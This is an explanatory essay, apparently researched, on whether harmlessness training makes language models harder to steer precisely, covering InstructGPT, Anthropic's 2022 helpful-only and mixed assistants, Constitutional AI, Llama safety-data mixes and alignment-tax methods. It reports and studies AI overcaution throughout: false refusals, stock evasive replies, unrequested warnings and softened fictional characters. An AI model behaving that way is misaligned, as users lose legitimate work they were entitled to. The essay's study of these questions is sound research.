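# Does Harmlessness Training Make Language Models Harder to Steer Precisely?

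## Harmlessness training and precise steering: what the terms mean

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to avoid harmful output, such as instructions for a weapon or encouragement to self-harm. This is called harmlessness training, or safety training. Critics say it makes models worse at doing exactly what users ask, even when the request is harmless. Some add that ordinary users then turn to adversarial prompting, commonly called "jailbreaking", which means wording a prompt to get output that the developer trained the model to withhold.

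Suppose a crime novelist asks a language model for a speech in which a loan shark frightens a baker who is behind on his payments. The speech should run about 150 words and never state a threat. Writing it wouldn't help anyone commit a crime. The model can still get the speech wrong in several ways, and harmlessness training would explain only some of them.

### From text prediction to assistant

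Developers begin with pretraining, in which they feed the model an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions of the next word. The result is a base model, which continues documents and has not been trained to answer people. Given the novelist's request, it may write the speech, or it may write three more requests of the same kind, because web pages often contain lists of writing prompts.

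Post-training covers everything that developers do to the model afterwards. An influential recipe came from OpenAI, where Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned the base model GPT-3 into an assistant named InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and went through three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts in all. Training on examples of instructions carried out well is instruction tuning, and a model that has had it is a "tuned" model.
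2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. From the rankings the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how much the contractors would like the answer.
3. The tuned model wrote answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm shifted the tuned model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

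Steps two and three make up reinforcement learning from human feedback. Many developers have since changed the details. Some train directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and some replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer.

Post-training made InstructGPT easier to control, which counts against the critics' case. The contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time and found that it followed explicit limits, such as "two paragraphs or less", more often. But InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers called this loss an "alignment tax" (the score before alignment training minus the score after it), and they removed much of it by mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the third step.

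### Where the harmlessness data goes in

Developers can train for harmlessness at each of those steps. A contractor can write a refusal as the example answer to a dangerous request, or rank a safe answer above a more obliging one, and a developer can base a reward on written rules. InstructGPT had fairly little harmlessness training. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, even when a request was potentially harmful, and asked contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. InstructGPT's improvement at following explicit limits is therefore weak evidence about what heavy harmlessness training would do.

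Developers now write long documents describing how they want their models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, mostly describes values and judgment, with a few absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user can switch off, from defaults, which a user can change by asking. For example, the default is to avoid abuse, but a user who asks for a roast should generally get one, which is close to the novelist's case. According to the post, instruction following, safety boundaries and personality often need different training techniques and go wrong in different ways. "Post-training" therefore covers several kinds of training.

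Harmlessness training also no longer has a clear starting point. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) moved it into pretraining by filtering unsafe text, rephrasing it and adding passages of moral education. The paper reports that filtering alone backfired, as a model trained only on the safe subset was at greater risk. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes adding safety reasoning between pretraining and post-training. For one small model, Qwen3-4B, this reduced the attack success rate to 5.9%, from 11.4% with post-training alone, and raised the usefulness score from 63.7% to 75.0%. A base model may therefore already have been trained on harmlessness data.

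### Four kinds of control

People who complain that a model "won't do what I ask" can mean at least four things.

**Following an explicit instruction.** The novelist might ask for at least 150 words, no use of the word "kill", and a fixed closing line. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the standard test of this skill. It has 541 prompts, each with one or more instructions that a short program can check. The 25 types of instruction include word counts, required or forbidden words, the number of bullet points, no commas, and all capitals. For the strict score, the program checks the answer as the model gave it. The loose score also accepts an answer that passes after the program strips bold or italic marks, or removes the first or last line, where chatbots tend to put remarks like "Sure, here it is". In 2023, GPT-4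 met every instruction in 77% of the prompts on the strict score.

A program can check only the features of a text that it can detect. Zhou and colleagues give "write with a funny tone" as an instruction whose standard is too unclear to check, and "menacing" has the same problem. A speech that is supposed to be menacing could pass every check without frightening anyone.

IFEval is also out of date. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) found that models with as few as two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored above 80% on it, while leading models of the day scored below 50% on 58 types of constraint that were new to them. Much of the apparent skill was familiarity with IFEval's 25 types of constraint. The strongest models of 2026 do far better on richer tests, though unevenly. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues,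 2026) tested 17 models on drafting documents and scored the content as well as the form. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 when each demand applied to a particular part of an outline. When the demands applied to the whole text, no model scored above 0.85 on either set of tasks.

Precise steering can mean changing the output by the right amount. "Slightly more formal" and "much more formal" are different requests, and a pass-or-fail test doesn't distinguish a small overshoot from a large one. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) treats a text as a point in a space whose axes are measurable properties (reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length), each scaled from 0 to 1. The original text, the user's target and the model's rewrite are all points in this space. Steering error is the straight-line distance between the rewrite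 and the target. Miscalibration is the part of that error along the direction the user asked for, divided by the size of the requested change.

**Changing one property and leaving the others alone.** The rest of the steering error is side effects, meaning movement perpendicular to the requested change. Chang and colleagues divide it by the total distance the text moved. Suppose the novelist has a draft at 0.4 for formality and 0.4 for length, and wants formality at 0.7 with the length unchanged. The rewrite lands at 0.6 for both. Formality is 0.1 short of a requested increase of 0.3, so miscalibration is about 0.33. Length has changed by 0.2 out of a total movement of about 0.28, so the side-effect score is about 0.71. An examiner who checked only whether the text became more formal would pass this rewrite.

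These two kinds of control are the core of steerability, which is how reliably a user can move a model's output to a chosen target, by the intended amount and without unwanted changes. In-context steerability is steerability through the prompt alone, using instructions, descriptions or examples. *Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models*, an abstract on the same approach, warns that progress in instruction following may not carry over to steerability.

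**Reproducing a given person's style or view.** The model is asked to write as a particular novelist would, or to give the opinions of a particular retired dock worker. A tester can give the model a description of the person or samples of their writing, then compare its output with other writing or answers from that person that were held back. A model that meets word counts exactly may still fail this test because it writes in the same voice for everyone.

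Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that fitting a single reward to many people's preferences pulls a model towards an artificial middle that matches no real group. This is best read as a hypothesis, because theirs is a position paper and its small pilot test examined other failures. If it is right, even a reward model trained only on helpfulness would make the model's voices more alike.

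### Five ways to spoil a villain

The most obvious failure in the loan shark example is a refusal, which counts as a false refusal because the request is harmless. The model may instead write a good speech but add a warning that intimidation is illegal. It may soften the character, so that the loan shark worries about the baker's family and suggests a payment plan. It may keep the menace but lose the voice, so that a street criminal speaks in tidy, balanced paragraphs like a customer-service agent. Or the speech may be bad because the model cannot write menace.

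It is natural to suspect that harmlessness training causes the refusal and the warning. Anthropic treats both as faults. Askell and colleagues want Claude to avoid over-cautious behaviours such as refusing to engage with fiction, adding needless caveats, moralizing, and giving a watered-down version of the task without telling the user why. This shows that a developer recognises the problem, but not how often it happens.

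The cause of the softened character is harder to identify. Training on examples of safe behaviour could produce him, but so could training on the rankings of contractors who preferred pleasant answers when nobody had mentioned safety. The customer-service voice looks more like a product of instruction tuning, which trains the model on thousands of helpful answers, hardly any of them in a criminal's voice. If the model simply lacks the ability, it should also fail without harmlessness training. Users can easily notice a refusal, but they may assume a softened villain is the best the model can do.

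### Three claims that need separate evidence

The critics conflate three claims: that post-training reduces steerability, that the harmlessness part of post-training is the cause, and that users turn to adversarial prompting as a result.

The first claim could be true even if the second is false. For example, Pyatkin and colleagues further trained a tuned model with a reward only for satisfying checkable constraints. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Models trained this way tend to put the constraint ahead of the task. If a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, the recipe suffers. The user has then lost some control over the result because of training in obedience, not harmlessness.

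The second claim can be true even if the first is false. Instruction tuning might add a lot of control, and harmlessness training might take a little of it away. The finished assistant would then be easier to steer than its base model, but harder to steer than it would have been without harmlessness training. InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 does not rule this out.

The third claim also does not follow from the first two. A novelist who gets a weak speech can rephrase the request, write the speech by hand, try another company's model or give up. People attempt jailbreaks out of curiosity, for fun, or because they want the harmful output, so a large number of attempts would not show that frustrated novelists are making them. Supporting the third claim requires evidence about the same people before and after a harmless request fails.

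### The comparison that would isolate the cause

To test the second claim, a researcher would post-train the same base model twice, changing only whether the harmlessness data is included. The version trained without it is a helpful-only model. The researcher would then give both versions the same harmless requests, and any reliable difference in control would be due to the harmlessness data.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented post-training recipe, makes this sort of comparison for the instruction-tuning stage. Removing the safety data from the training mix left most skills other than safety roughly the same, while removing data written to teach particular skills lowered scores on mathematics, coding and IFEval. This is evidence against a large general loss of ability from safety data, but it covers only one recipe and one stage, and these benchmarks would not detect a villain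 written as milder than the user requested.

Even a removal experiment needs care, because taking out one part of the training data changes the proportions of the rest. *AgentAlign* (2025) trained a tuned model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on a mixture of harmful requests to refuse and harmless ones to carry out. Without the harmless examples, performance on harmless tasks dropped from 64.2% to around 35% and the model refused more of them. Without the harmful examples, it lost most of its safety. "Harmlessness training" can therefore mean a treatment that greatly reduces performance on harmless tasks or one that reduces it much less, depending on the other training data.

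Researchers more often compare a base model with its tuned version, because developers publish such pairs and seldom publish a helpful-only model. That comparison can support the first claim but can't settle the second, because tuning also teaches the model a conversational format, a house style, contractors' preferences and perhaps a habit of satisfying checkers. The result also depends on how the researcher prompts the base model. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but 71% of the time when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few worked examples.

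*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares twelve published versions of OLMo 3, an open model. On one safety test, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, the instruction-tuned version 3.0%, and the final version of that branch, after reinforcement learning, 3.9%. In a separate family of reinforcement-learning runs, the rate was 10.3% for the version trained for instruction following and 55.7% for the one trained on general data. Unsafe output evidently varies a great deal with the training objective, but the versions also differ in their data, and the paper cautions that comparing them does not isolate the effect of any one kind of training.

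Studies of chatbots in everyday use must also account for the product built around the model. As OpenAI points out, this includes stored memories, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement. If the novelist's request fails there, the cause may be one of these layers rather than the model's training.

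## The 2022 experiments with helpful-only and harmlessness-trained models

In 2022, Anthropic trained the same base models with and without harmlessness data and published how people rated the results. OpenAI's InstructGPT, also from spring 2022, is useful for comparison because it had so little harmlessness training. The largest models had 52 billion and 175 billion parameters and were far weaker than the assistants of 2026, so their scores are no guide to current products. The experiments still matter because matched comparisons of this kind are rare.

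### The alignment tax and who paid it

Before InstructGPT, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used the phrase "alignment tax" in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* for the worry that aligned models might be weaker than unaligned ones. They measured it without harmlessness training, by comparing scores on each task with and without a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two tests of writing Python code, small models did worse with the prompt, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse with it. None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request, so these losses came from prompting the models to act as an assistant.

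InstructGPT had a much larger drop in performance. Ouyang and colleagues report these scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no worked examples. All scores are out of 100, and those for the first three tests measure overlap with a reference answer.

| Test | GPT-3 | InstructGPT, no pretraining text mixed in | InstructGPT, pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
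| SQuAD 2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading with counting and arithmetic) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The repair changed what the model was rewarded for in the reinforcement-learning step. The algorithm maximized the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + γ log π(z)

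Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the instruction-tuned model it started from, and z is a passage of ordinary pretraining text. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from π₀, and the third rewards it for still predicting ordinary text well. Setting γ to zero gives the middle column of the table, and setting it to 27.8 gives the last. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, strengthening the second term's penalty by raising β to 100 times its default did not restore the scores, and it lowered the reward model's ratings of the answers.

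On DROP, the repair recovered only about 2 of the 14 lost points. Most of that loss came before any reinforcement learning, as instruction tuning alone had already lowered the score to 15.8. The repair worked better when the prompt included worked examples, where the score fell from 35.3 to 27.8 and recovered to 33.3. InstructGPT's performance losses are therefore poor evidence against harmlessness training, though critics cite them, because its training put helpfulness first and much of the loss came from imitating contractors' answers.

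In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on both helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. They then compared them with their base models on seven public tests of knowledge, language and common sense. Models below about 10 billion parameters lost accuracy. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models beat their base models when the prompt had no worked examples and matched them when it had some, which the researchers called an "alignment bonus".

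The small models may have been at a disadvantage because almost all the preference data came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, which answered differently. The bonus was also modest. For example, training improved the large code-writing models slightly less than a good prompt alone did. Even where training helped overall, a gain from the helpfulness data could have outweighed a loss from the harmlessness data.

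### Control by plain instructions

Base models were already hard to steer, which matters for any claim that post-training made models harder to steer. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story prompts, none of them about a frog. InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, wrote the story. The researchers chose this example to make their point, but their contractors also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

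A preference for one answer over another is only indirect evidence of control, but a less noticed result in the same paper is more direct. Ouyang and colleagues had the 175-billion-parameter models complete sentences, some of which already began offensively, and an automatic scorer rated the toxicity of each completion from 0 to 1. GPT-3 averaged 0.233 when told to be "polite, respectful, and unbiased" and 0.285 when told to use "maximally biased and offensive language". InstructGPT averaged 0.196 and 0.400 under the same instructions. The difference between its two averages was about four times as large as GPT-3's, because it was less toxic than GPT-3 under the polite instruction and more toxic under the offensive one.

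This is good evidence that post-training created steerability by plain instructions. It also shows what harmlessness training is meant to remove. A developer who trains the model to decline the second instruction deliberately narrows that range, and few critics object to losing the toxic end of it. Critics complain that the loss extends to requests like the loan shark's speech, and the InstructGPT results can't show whether it does.

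Many of the test prompts came from people already using InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, although the ratings changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The tuned model also still followed instructions imprecisely. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that it did worse when a request combined several conditions, as in "list 10 movies made in the 1930's set in France", or specified the number of sentences in a summary.

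The model also hedged when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, beginning its answer by explaining that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers had told their contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts, and they suspected that the reward model had therefore learned to score hedged answers highly. A user who saw only the answer might well blame safety training.

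### Helpful-only against mixed training

Anthropic's April experiment came much closer to isolating harmlessness. Paid crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two answers at every turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any kind of writing or question and chose the more helpful and honest answer. For the red-team data, they tried to provoke the model into something harmful and chose the *more harmful* answer. The core collection held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-team comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 red-team comparisons.

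Bai and colleagues used these choices to train preference models (their name for reward models), which they then used to train assistants. They trained a helpful-only assistant using the first collection and a mixed assistant using both.

The helpfulness and harmlessness data conflicted. A preference model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other, so a model trained only on red-team data tended to pick the less helpful answer to an ordinary request. A preference model trained on a mixture could learn to judge both, and large models did so more easily. When the researchers raised the weight on the harmlessness data from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest.

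Among the finished assistants, the helpful-only version was far easier to provoke into harmful output. Crowdworkers also preferred it to the mixed version when they judged helpfulness alone. The critics are right that, with the base model held fixed, adding harmlessness data made the assistant somewhat less helpful. Bai and colleagues acknowledged this and expected caution to keep reducing performance slightly.

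The loss of helpfulness was not large or consistent enough to appear in every test. In another test, Anthropic hired professional writers to compose both sides of some conversations, and crowdworkers compared the writers' answers with the models'. The crowdworkers preferred the mixed assistant to the writers 56% of the time and the helpful-only assistant 51% of the time, reversing the earlier ranking of the two models. The researchers attributed this to the writers' prompts, many of which they considered easy. The harmlessness data therefore did no visible damage on easy, innocent requests.

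The crowdworkers decided for themselves what "helpful" meant in these ratings, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their choices only about 63% of the time. The workers picked the better of two answers, which doesn't measure whether the tone changed by the amount requested or whether the length stayed the same. The closest thing to a test of voice is a single dialogue, in which a researcher asked the mixed assistant to summarize *Blood Meridian*, Cormac McCarthy's very violent novel, in the style of a valley girl. It did so enthusiastically, including the massacres, and then rewrote the summary in the style of Bertrand Russell. Bai and colleagues remark that the model was more likely to say something offensive when imitating a style. One dialogue is weak evidence, but it does show that a model with harmlessness training in 2022 could still write in a voice quite unlike the assistant's.

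### How the evasiveness arose

Earlier in the same project, many of the mixed assistants did worse, giving the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive and recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues attributed this to harmlessness being much easier to learn than helpfulness. To score well on a red-team prompt, a model only has to recognize that the topic is sensitive and reply with something like "I can't answer that." During training, the assistants' harmlessness scores therefore rose to the top of the range in the human data, while their helpfulness scores stayed in the middle.

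Anthropic's data collection made this worse. Crowdworkers always continued from the more harmful answer, so the conversations became more harmful as they went on, and the data contained no examples of a good reply late in one. The model learned what to avoid but never saw the better response, which was to engage, explain the objection and perhaps talk the person out of the request. The researchers called this missing skill "hostage negotiation". Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem, and by adjusting that share the researchers could produce models ranging from extremely avoidant to almost always willing to engage.

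So the harmlessness data did cause the evasiveness, as critics suspect, but it was harmlessness data of a particular and rather crude kind. Eight months later Anthropic tried a different kind. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, began with a helpful-only assistant and dropped human judgments of harm altogether:

1. The assistant answered red-team prompts, usually harmfully. The researchers then had it criticize each answer against one of 16 short written principles and rewrite it, several times over.
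2. They trained a base model on the rewrites, together with ordinary helpful answers.
3. A second model compared pairs of answers and chose the less harmful one according to a principle. These choices, mixed with human judgments of helpfulness, trained the preference model for a final round of reinforcement learning.

The resulting assistants were almost never evasive. They explained their objections to harmful requests, and crowdworkers rated them less harmful than the earlier mixed assistants at the same level of helpfulness. The researchers reported that the assistants became less harmful without losing much helpfulness. But the older trade-off remained among the models trained on human feedback, where the helpful-only assistant was still more helpful than the mixed one.

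It is hard to judge how much safer the new assistants were, because for this comparison Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The mixed assistants had been trained on older data that was collected without that instruction and probably rewarded evasion. Their harmlessness ratings even declined late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect this was because the assistants had become more evasive. The comparison still shows convincingly that a developer can train for harmlessness without producing stock refusals.

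With too much training, the new method also made the assistants harsh with people who made harmful requests, or led them to add phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to red-team prompts. Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction helped, as did limiting how confident the second model's choices could be. These behaviors aren't refusals, but they would still spoil the portrayal of a fictional character such as a loan shark. However, the harmlessness prompts in these experiments were attempts to draw out harmful content, and the researchers did not separately test whether the harshness or the reassurance also appeared in innocent fiction.

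*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still describes helpfulness and harmlessness as sometimes in conflict, and calls training on both kinds of data an integral part of model development. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) describes training the two preferences separately and combining them only when the model is in use. The combined model refused fewer harmless factual questions than models trained with the usual reinforcement learning. The paper suggests this is because the usual method trains too hard on harmlessness. Anthropic reached the same explanation in 2022, but it remains a hypothesis.

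### A matched test of precise instructions

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) used Anthropic's 2022 preference data to study a question closer to the critics'. They trained 54 reward models from two families of small language models, SmolLM2 and GPT-2, each on the helpfulness data, the harmlessness data or both. One test required the reward model to pick the answer that followed a precise instruction.

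The helpfulness-trained models were right 23.3% of the time, the mixed models 22.6% and the harmlessness-trained models 26.3%. Adding harmlessness data to helpfulness data made almost no difference, but all three scores are close to the 25% that guessing would get on a test with four candidate answers. None of these models had learned to recognize precise instruction following, so the results can't show whether harmlessness training damages that skill.

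The differences were clearer on another set of tests, in which each item pairs an answer that follows the instruction with one that looks attractive but doesn't. The harmlessness-trained models chose correctly 64% to 74% of the time, and the helpfulness-trained models only 21% to 41%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to fool. But the harmlessness-trained models may simply have preferred the less eager answer, which would raise their scores on these tests without any better understanding of instructions. That preference would also lower their scores on easy tests of ordinary helpfulness, and on one such test they were right only 17.8% of the time, against 87.4% for the helpfulness-trained models.

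The mixed models behaved much like the helpfulness-trained ones on these trick questions, so they did not inherit the supposed benefit. On ordinary tests, they scored a few points below the helpfulness-trained models in some cases and matched or beat them in others. Tanwar and Atanasova also found that nearly half of the units most active for one objective were among the most active for the other. Copying the activity of these shared units into a mixed model shifted its judgments in opposite directions, depending on whether the activity came from a helpfulness-trained or a harmlessness-trained model. This overlap is a plausible mechanism for the tension between the two objectives in small models, where Anthropic's experiments also found the tension to be strongest. However, an assistant trained on such a reward model's scores might be better or worse at following precise instructions than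 the reward model is at recognizing when they are followed.

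## Adding safety training to a finished model

Another way to look for drawbacks of harmlessness training is to train a working assistant further on safety data alone and run the same tests before and after. The two versions differ only in the safety training, so these experiments come closer to isolating its effects than comparisons of a base model with its tuned version.

Experiments that add safety training to a finished model have two weaknesses. First, the starting models are usually published assistants, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose developers had already given them some harmlessness training, so the experiments measure the effect of adding more. Second, a neural network that trains on a narrow set of examples tends to lose skills that those examples don't exercise. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and a safety dataset can cause it just as a dataset of recipes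 can.

### Safety examples in the original mix

Two studies from 2023 largely avoided these problems by mixing safety examples into the tuning of a base model. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tuned small base models, including Meta's LLaMA 7B, on 20,000 general instructions and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful instruction, such as a request for a guide to breaking into a house, with a safe answer from GPT-3.5-turbo, usually a refusal. Without these examples, the tuned LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked by hand. Adding a few hundred, about 3% of the mix, made its answers much less harmful.

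General ability hardly changed on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges which of two answers to a request is better. The tuned LLaMA's answers beat those of a fixed comparison model 30.2% of the time with no safety examples and 33.0% of the time with 2,000, a difference within the noise. But the version with 2,000 examples was over-cautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The AlpacaEval results did not reveal this problem, and the novelist's loan shark request is closer to the dangerous-sounding questions than to an average AlpacaEval prompt.

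*Llama 2* (2023) reports a much larger version of this test. Meta trained six models on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness samples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety samples. As the safety share grew, average safety scores from Meta's own reward models rose steeply, while average helpfulness scores stayed level. The researchers suspected that helpfulness held steady because the models already had enough helpfulness data. False refusals became more common with more safety data, but even with all of it they reached only about 0.05% on ordinary prompts. They were far more frequent on 210 prompts that Meta had chosen to sound alarming, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack".

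When Meta's researchers chatted with the models, they noticed that those trained on more safety data answered some questions more conservatively, a change that the average helpfulness score did not show. Meta's testers also found that asking early models for a song, story or poem reliably produced harmful content, and Meta used data from these sessions in further training. Some of its safety data therefore probably resembled requests for fiction, which could make a model more cautious about fiction in general.

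Model size also matters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter model to become comparably safe, and that it was harder to limit both unsafe answers and false refusals in smaller models. Most of the later experiments use models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they may overstate the side effects of safety training in large models.

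### A formula for the tax

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the alignment tax as a formula:

tax = Φ(θ_before) − Φ(θ_after)

Here θ stands for all of the model's parameters and Φ for its score on a chosen set of tests. The tax is positive when the score falls and negative when it rises. For reasoning ability, *SAVeR²* (2026) instead sets the tax to zero if the score holds steady or improves. Under either definition, the tax depends on which tests Φ includes, so a tax of zero on mathematics is no evidence about tone.

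Sun and colleagues think that part of the tax comes from interference. Training changes the parameters in small steps, and a step that makes the model refuse a harmful request may also disturb parameters that it needs for something else. Their remedy, orthogonal gradient projection, removes the part of each step that would interfere:

1. They take small sets of general examples, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, with about 200 examples in each. For each set they compute a gradient, which is a list with one number per parameter showing how a small increase in that parameter would change the model's error.
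2. They convert these gradients into directions of length one at right angles to each other, u₁ and u₂.
3. They compute the gradient g for a batch of safety examples. Ordinary training would now move the parameters in the opposite direction to g.
4. They subtract the part of g that lies along the general directions, which leaves g′ = g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂.
5. They update the parameters with g′ instead of g. Every few steps they recompute u₁ and u₂, because these directions shift as the model changes.

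For example, suppose a model had only two parameters, its general ability depended only on the first, and the safety gradient was (3, 4). The projected gradient would be (0, 4). Each step would still make the model safer, though more slowly, and would leave its general ability unchanged. In a real model this holds only approximately, for small steps and for the skills that the general examples cover.

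### What happened to explicit instructions

Sun and colleagues trained two assistants on 10,000 safety examples in three ways: imitation of safe answers, preference training on pairs of safer and less safe answers, and one method followed by the other. They separately reported scores on IFEval, the test of instructions that a program can check.

| Starting model | Safety training | IFEval before | After, plain | Tax | After, with projection | Tax |
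|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Imitation | 67.28 | 57.12 | 10.16 | 60.26 | 7.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Preferences | 67.28 | 41.22 | 26.06 | 63.77 | 3.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Both | 67.28 | 43.25 | 24.03 | 57.67 | 9.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Imitation | 64.33 | 57.30 | 7.03 | 63.03 | 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Preferences | 64.33 | 63.22 | 1.11 | 63.40 | 0.93 |
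| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Both | 64.33 | 51.94 | 12.39 | 63.96 | 0.37 |

Plain preference training lowered Llama's score by 26 points on IFEval but only about 5 on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge. This is the best support so far for the critics' complaint, and a researcher who tested only knowledge would have missed most of the damage. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar result for plain safety fine-tuning, which lowered IFEval scores from 0.69 to between 0.46 and 0.58.

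It is less clear that harmlessness was responsible. Sun and colleagues also tried mixing 10,000 general examples into the safety data. If the refusals caused the damage, diluting them with ordinary answers should have helped. But with imitation training, adding them raised Llama's IFEval score by only 1.5 points and lowered Qwen's by almost 4. This looks more like forgetting, since the developers had put these assistants through long and careful post-training, and brief training on answers from another source may undo part of it, whatever the answers are about. The study's main comparison lacks the control that would settle the matter, the same assistant trained on the general examples alone.

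With preference training, the general examples did restore Llama's IFEval score, to 64.5, but they cancelled nearly all of the safety gain. On StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests on which higher scores here mean safer answers, the model scored 56.6 before training and 57.3 after. Projection gave a better balance, scoring 63.8 on IFEval and 85.9 on StrongREJECT, though plain preference training had reached 97.7 on StrongREJECT.

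Projection also protects some skills better than others, depending on which general examples are used. When Sun and colleagues used only the truthfulness set with Qwen, accuracy on short factual questions rose from 1.6% to 3.2%, but IFEval fell from 63.2 to 61.7. A developer who wanted to protect menacing dialogue would presumably need to include some in the general examples.

### A tax of 26 points and a tax below zero

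*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with five others on four small assistants. It measures general ability as the plain average of five tests: MMLU for knowledge, AlpacaEval for answering requests, GSM8K and MATH500 for mathematics, and HumanEval for writing code. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average fell from 63.64 to 37.82, a drop of 25.82 points, after training with W-DOOR, a method from 2025.

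| Starting model | Method | Average before | Average after | Tax | AlpacaEval before | AlpacaEval after | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | W-DOOR | 63.64 | 37.82 | 25.82 | 96.15 | 84.16 | 11.99 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SafeSteer | 63.64 | 63.18 | 0.46 | 96.15 | 95.27 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | SafeSteer | 63.61 | 62.86 | 0.75 | 92.80 | 90.80 | 2.00 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | SafeSteer | 71.68 | 71.39 | 0.29 | 96.02 | 94.78 | 1.24 |
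| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SafeSteer | 68.90 | 69.17 | −0.27 | 95.96 | 93.98 | 1.98 |

Mathematics and code account for almost nine-tenths of W-DOOR's loss. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the model's score fell from 66.34 to 1.44. The model also became barely any safer, as the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell only from 3.75% to 3.67%. Li and colleagues ran W-DOOR themselves, and its developers might have got better results. The figure of 25.82 is better evidence that a training run can go badly wrong than of how much harmlessness training reduces a model's abilities.

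SafeSteer works by changing very little:

1. The researchers record the model's internal activity on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions. From the difference they derive a "refusal direction", a pattern of activity that goes with refusing.
2. They add this pattern to the activity of a copy of the model at every word. The copy, which they call the teacher, now refuses everything, including harmless requests.
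3. They compare the teacher's word probabilities with the original model's and pick out the 50 tokens (words or parts of words) that the refusal direction most consistently makes more likely, such as "Sorry", "illegal" and "unethical".
4. A second copy, the student, writes its own answers to 100 harmful requests. Training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's, but the loss counts only those 50 tokens.

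The loss at each position is the sum, over those 50 tokens, of p_s log(p_s/p_t), where p_s is the student's probability for the token and p_t is the teacher's. Ordinary training of this kind would sum over the whole vocabulary.

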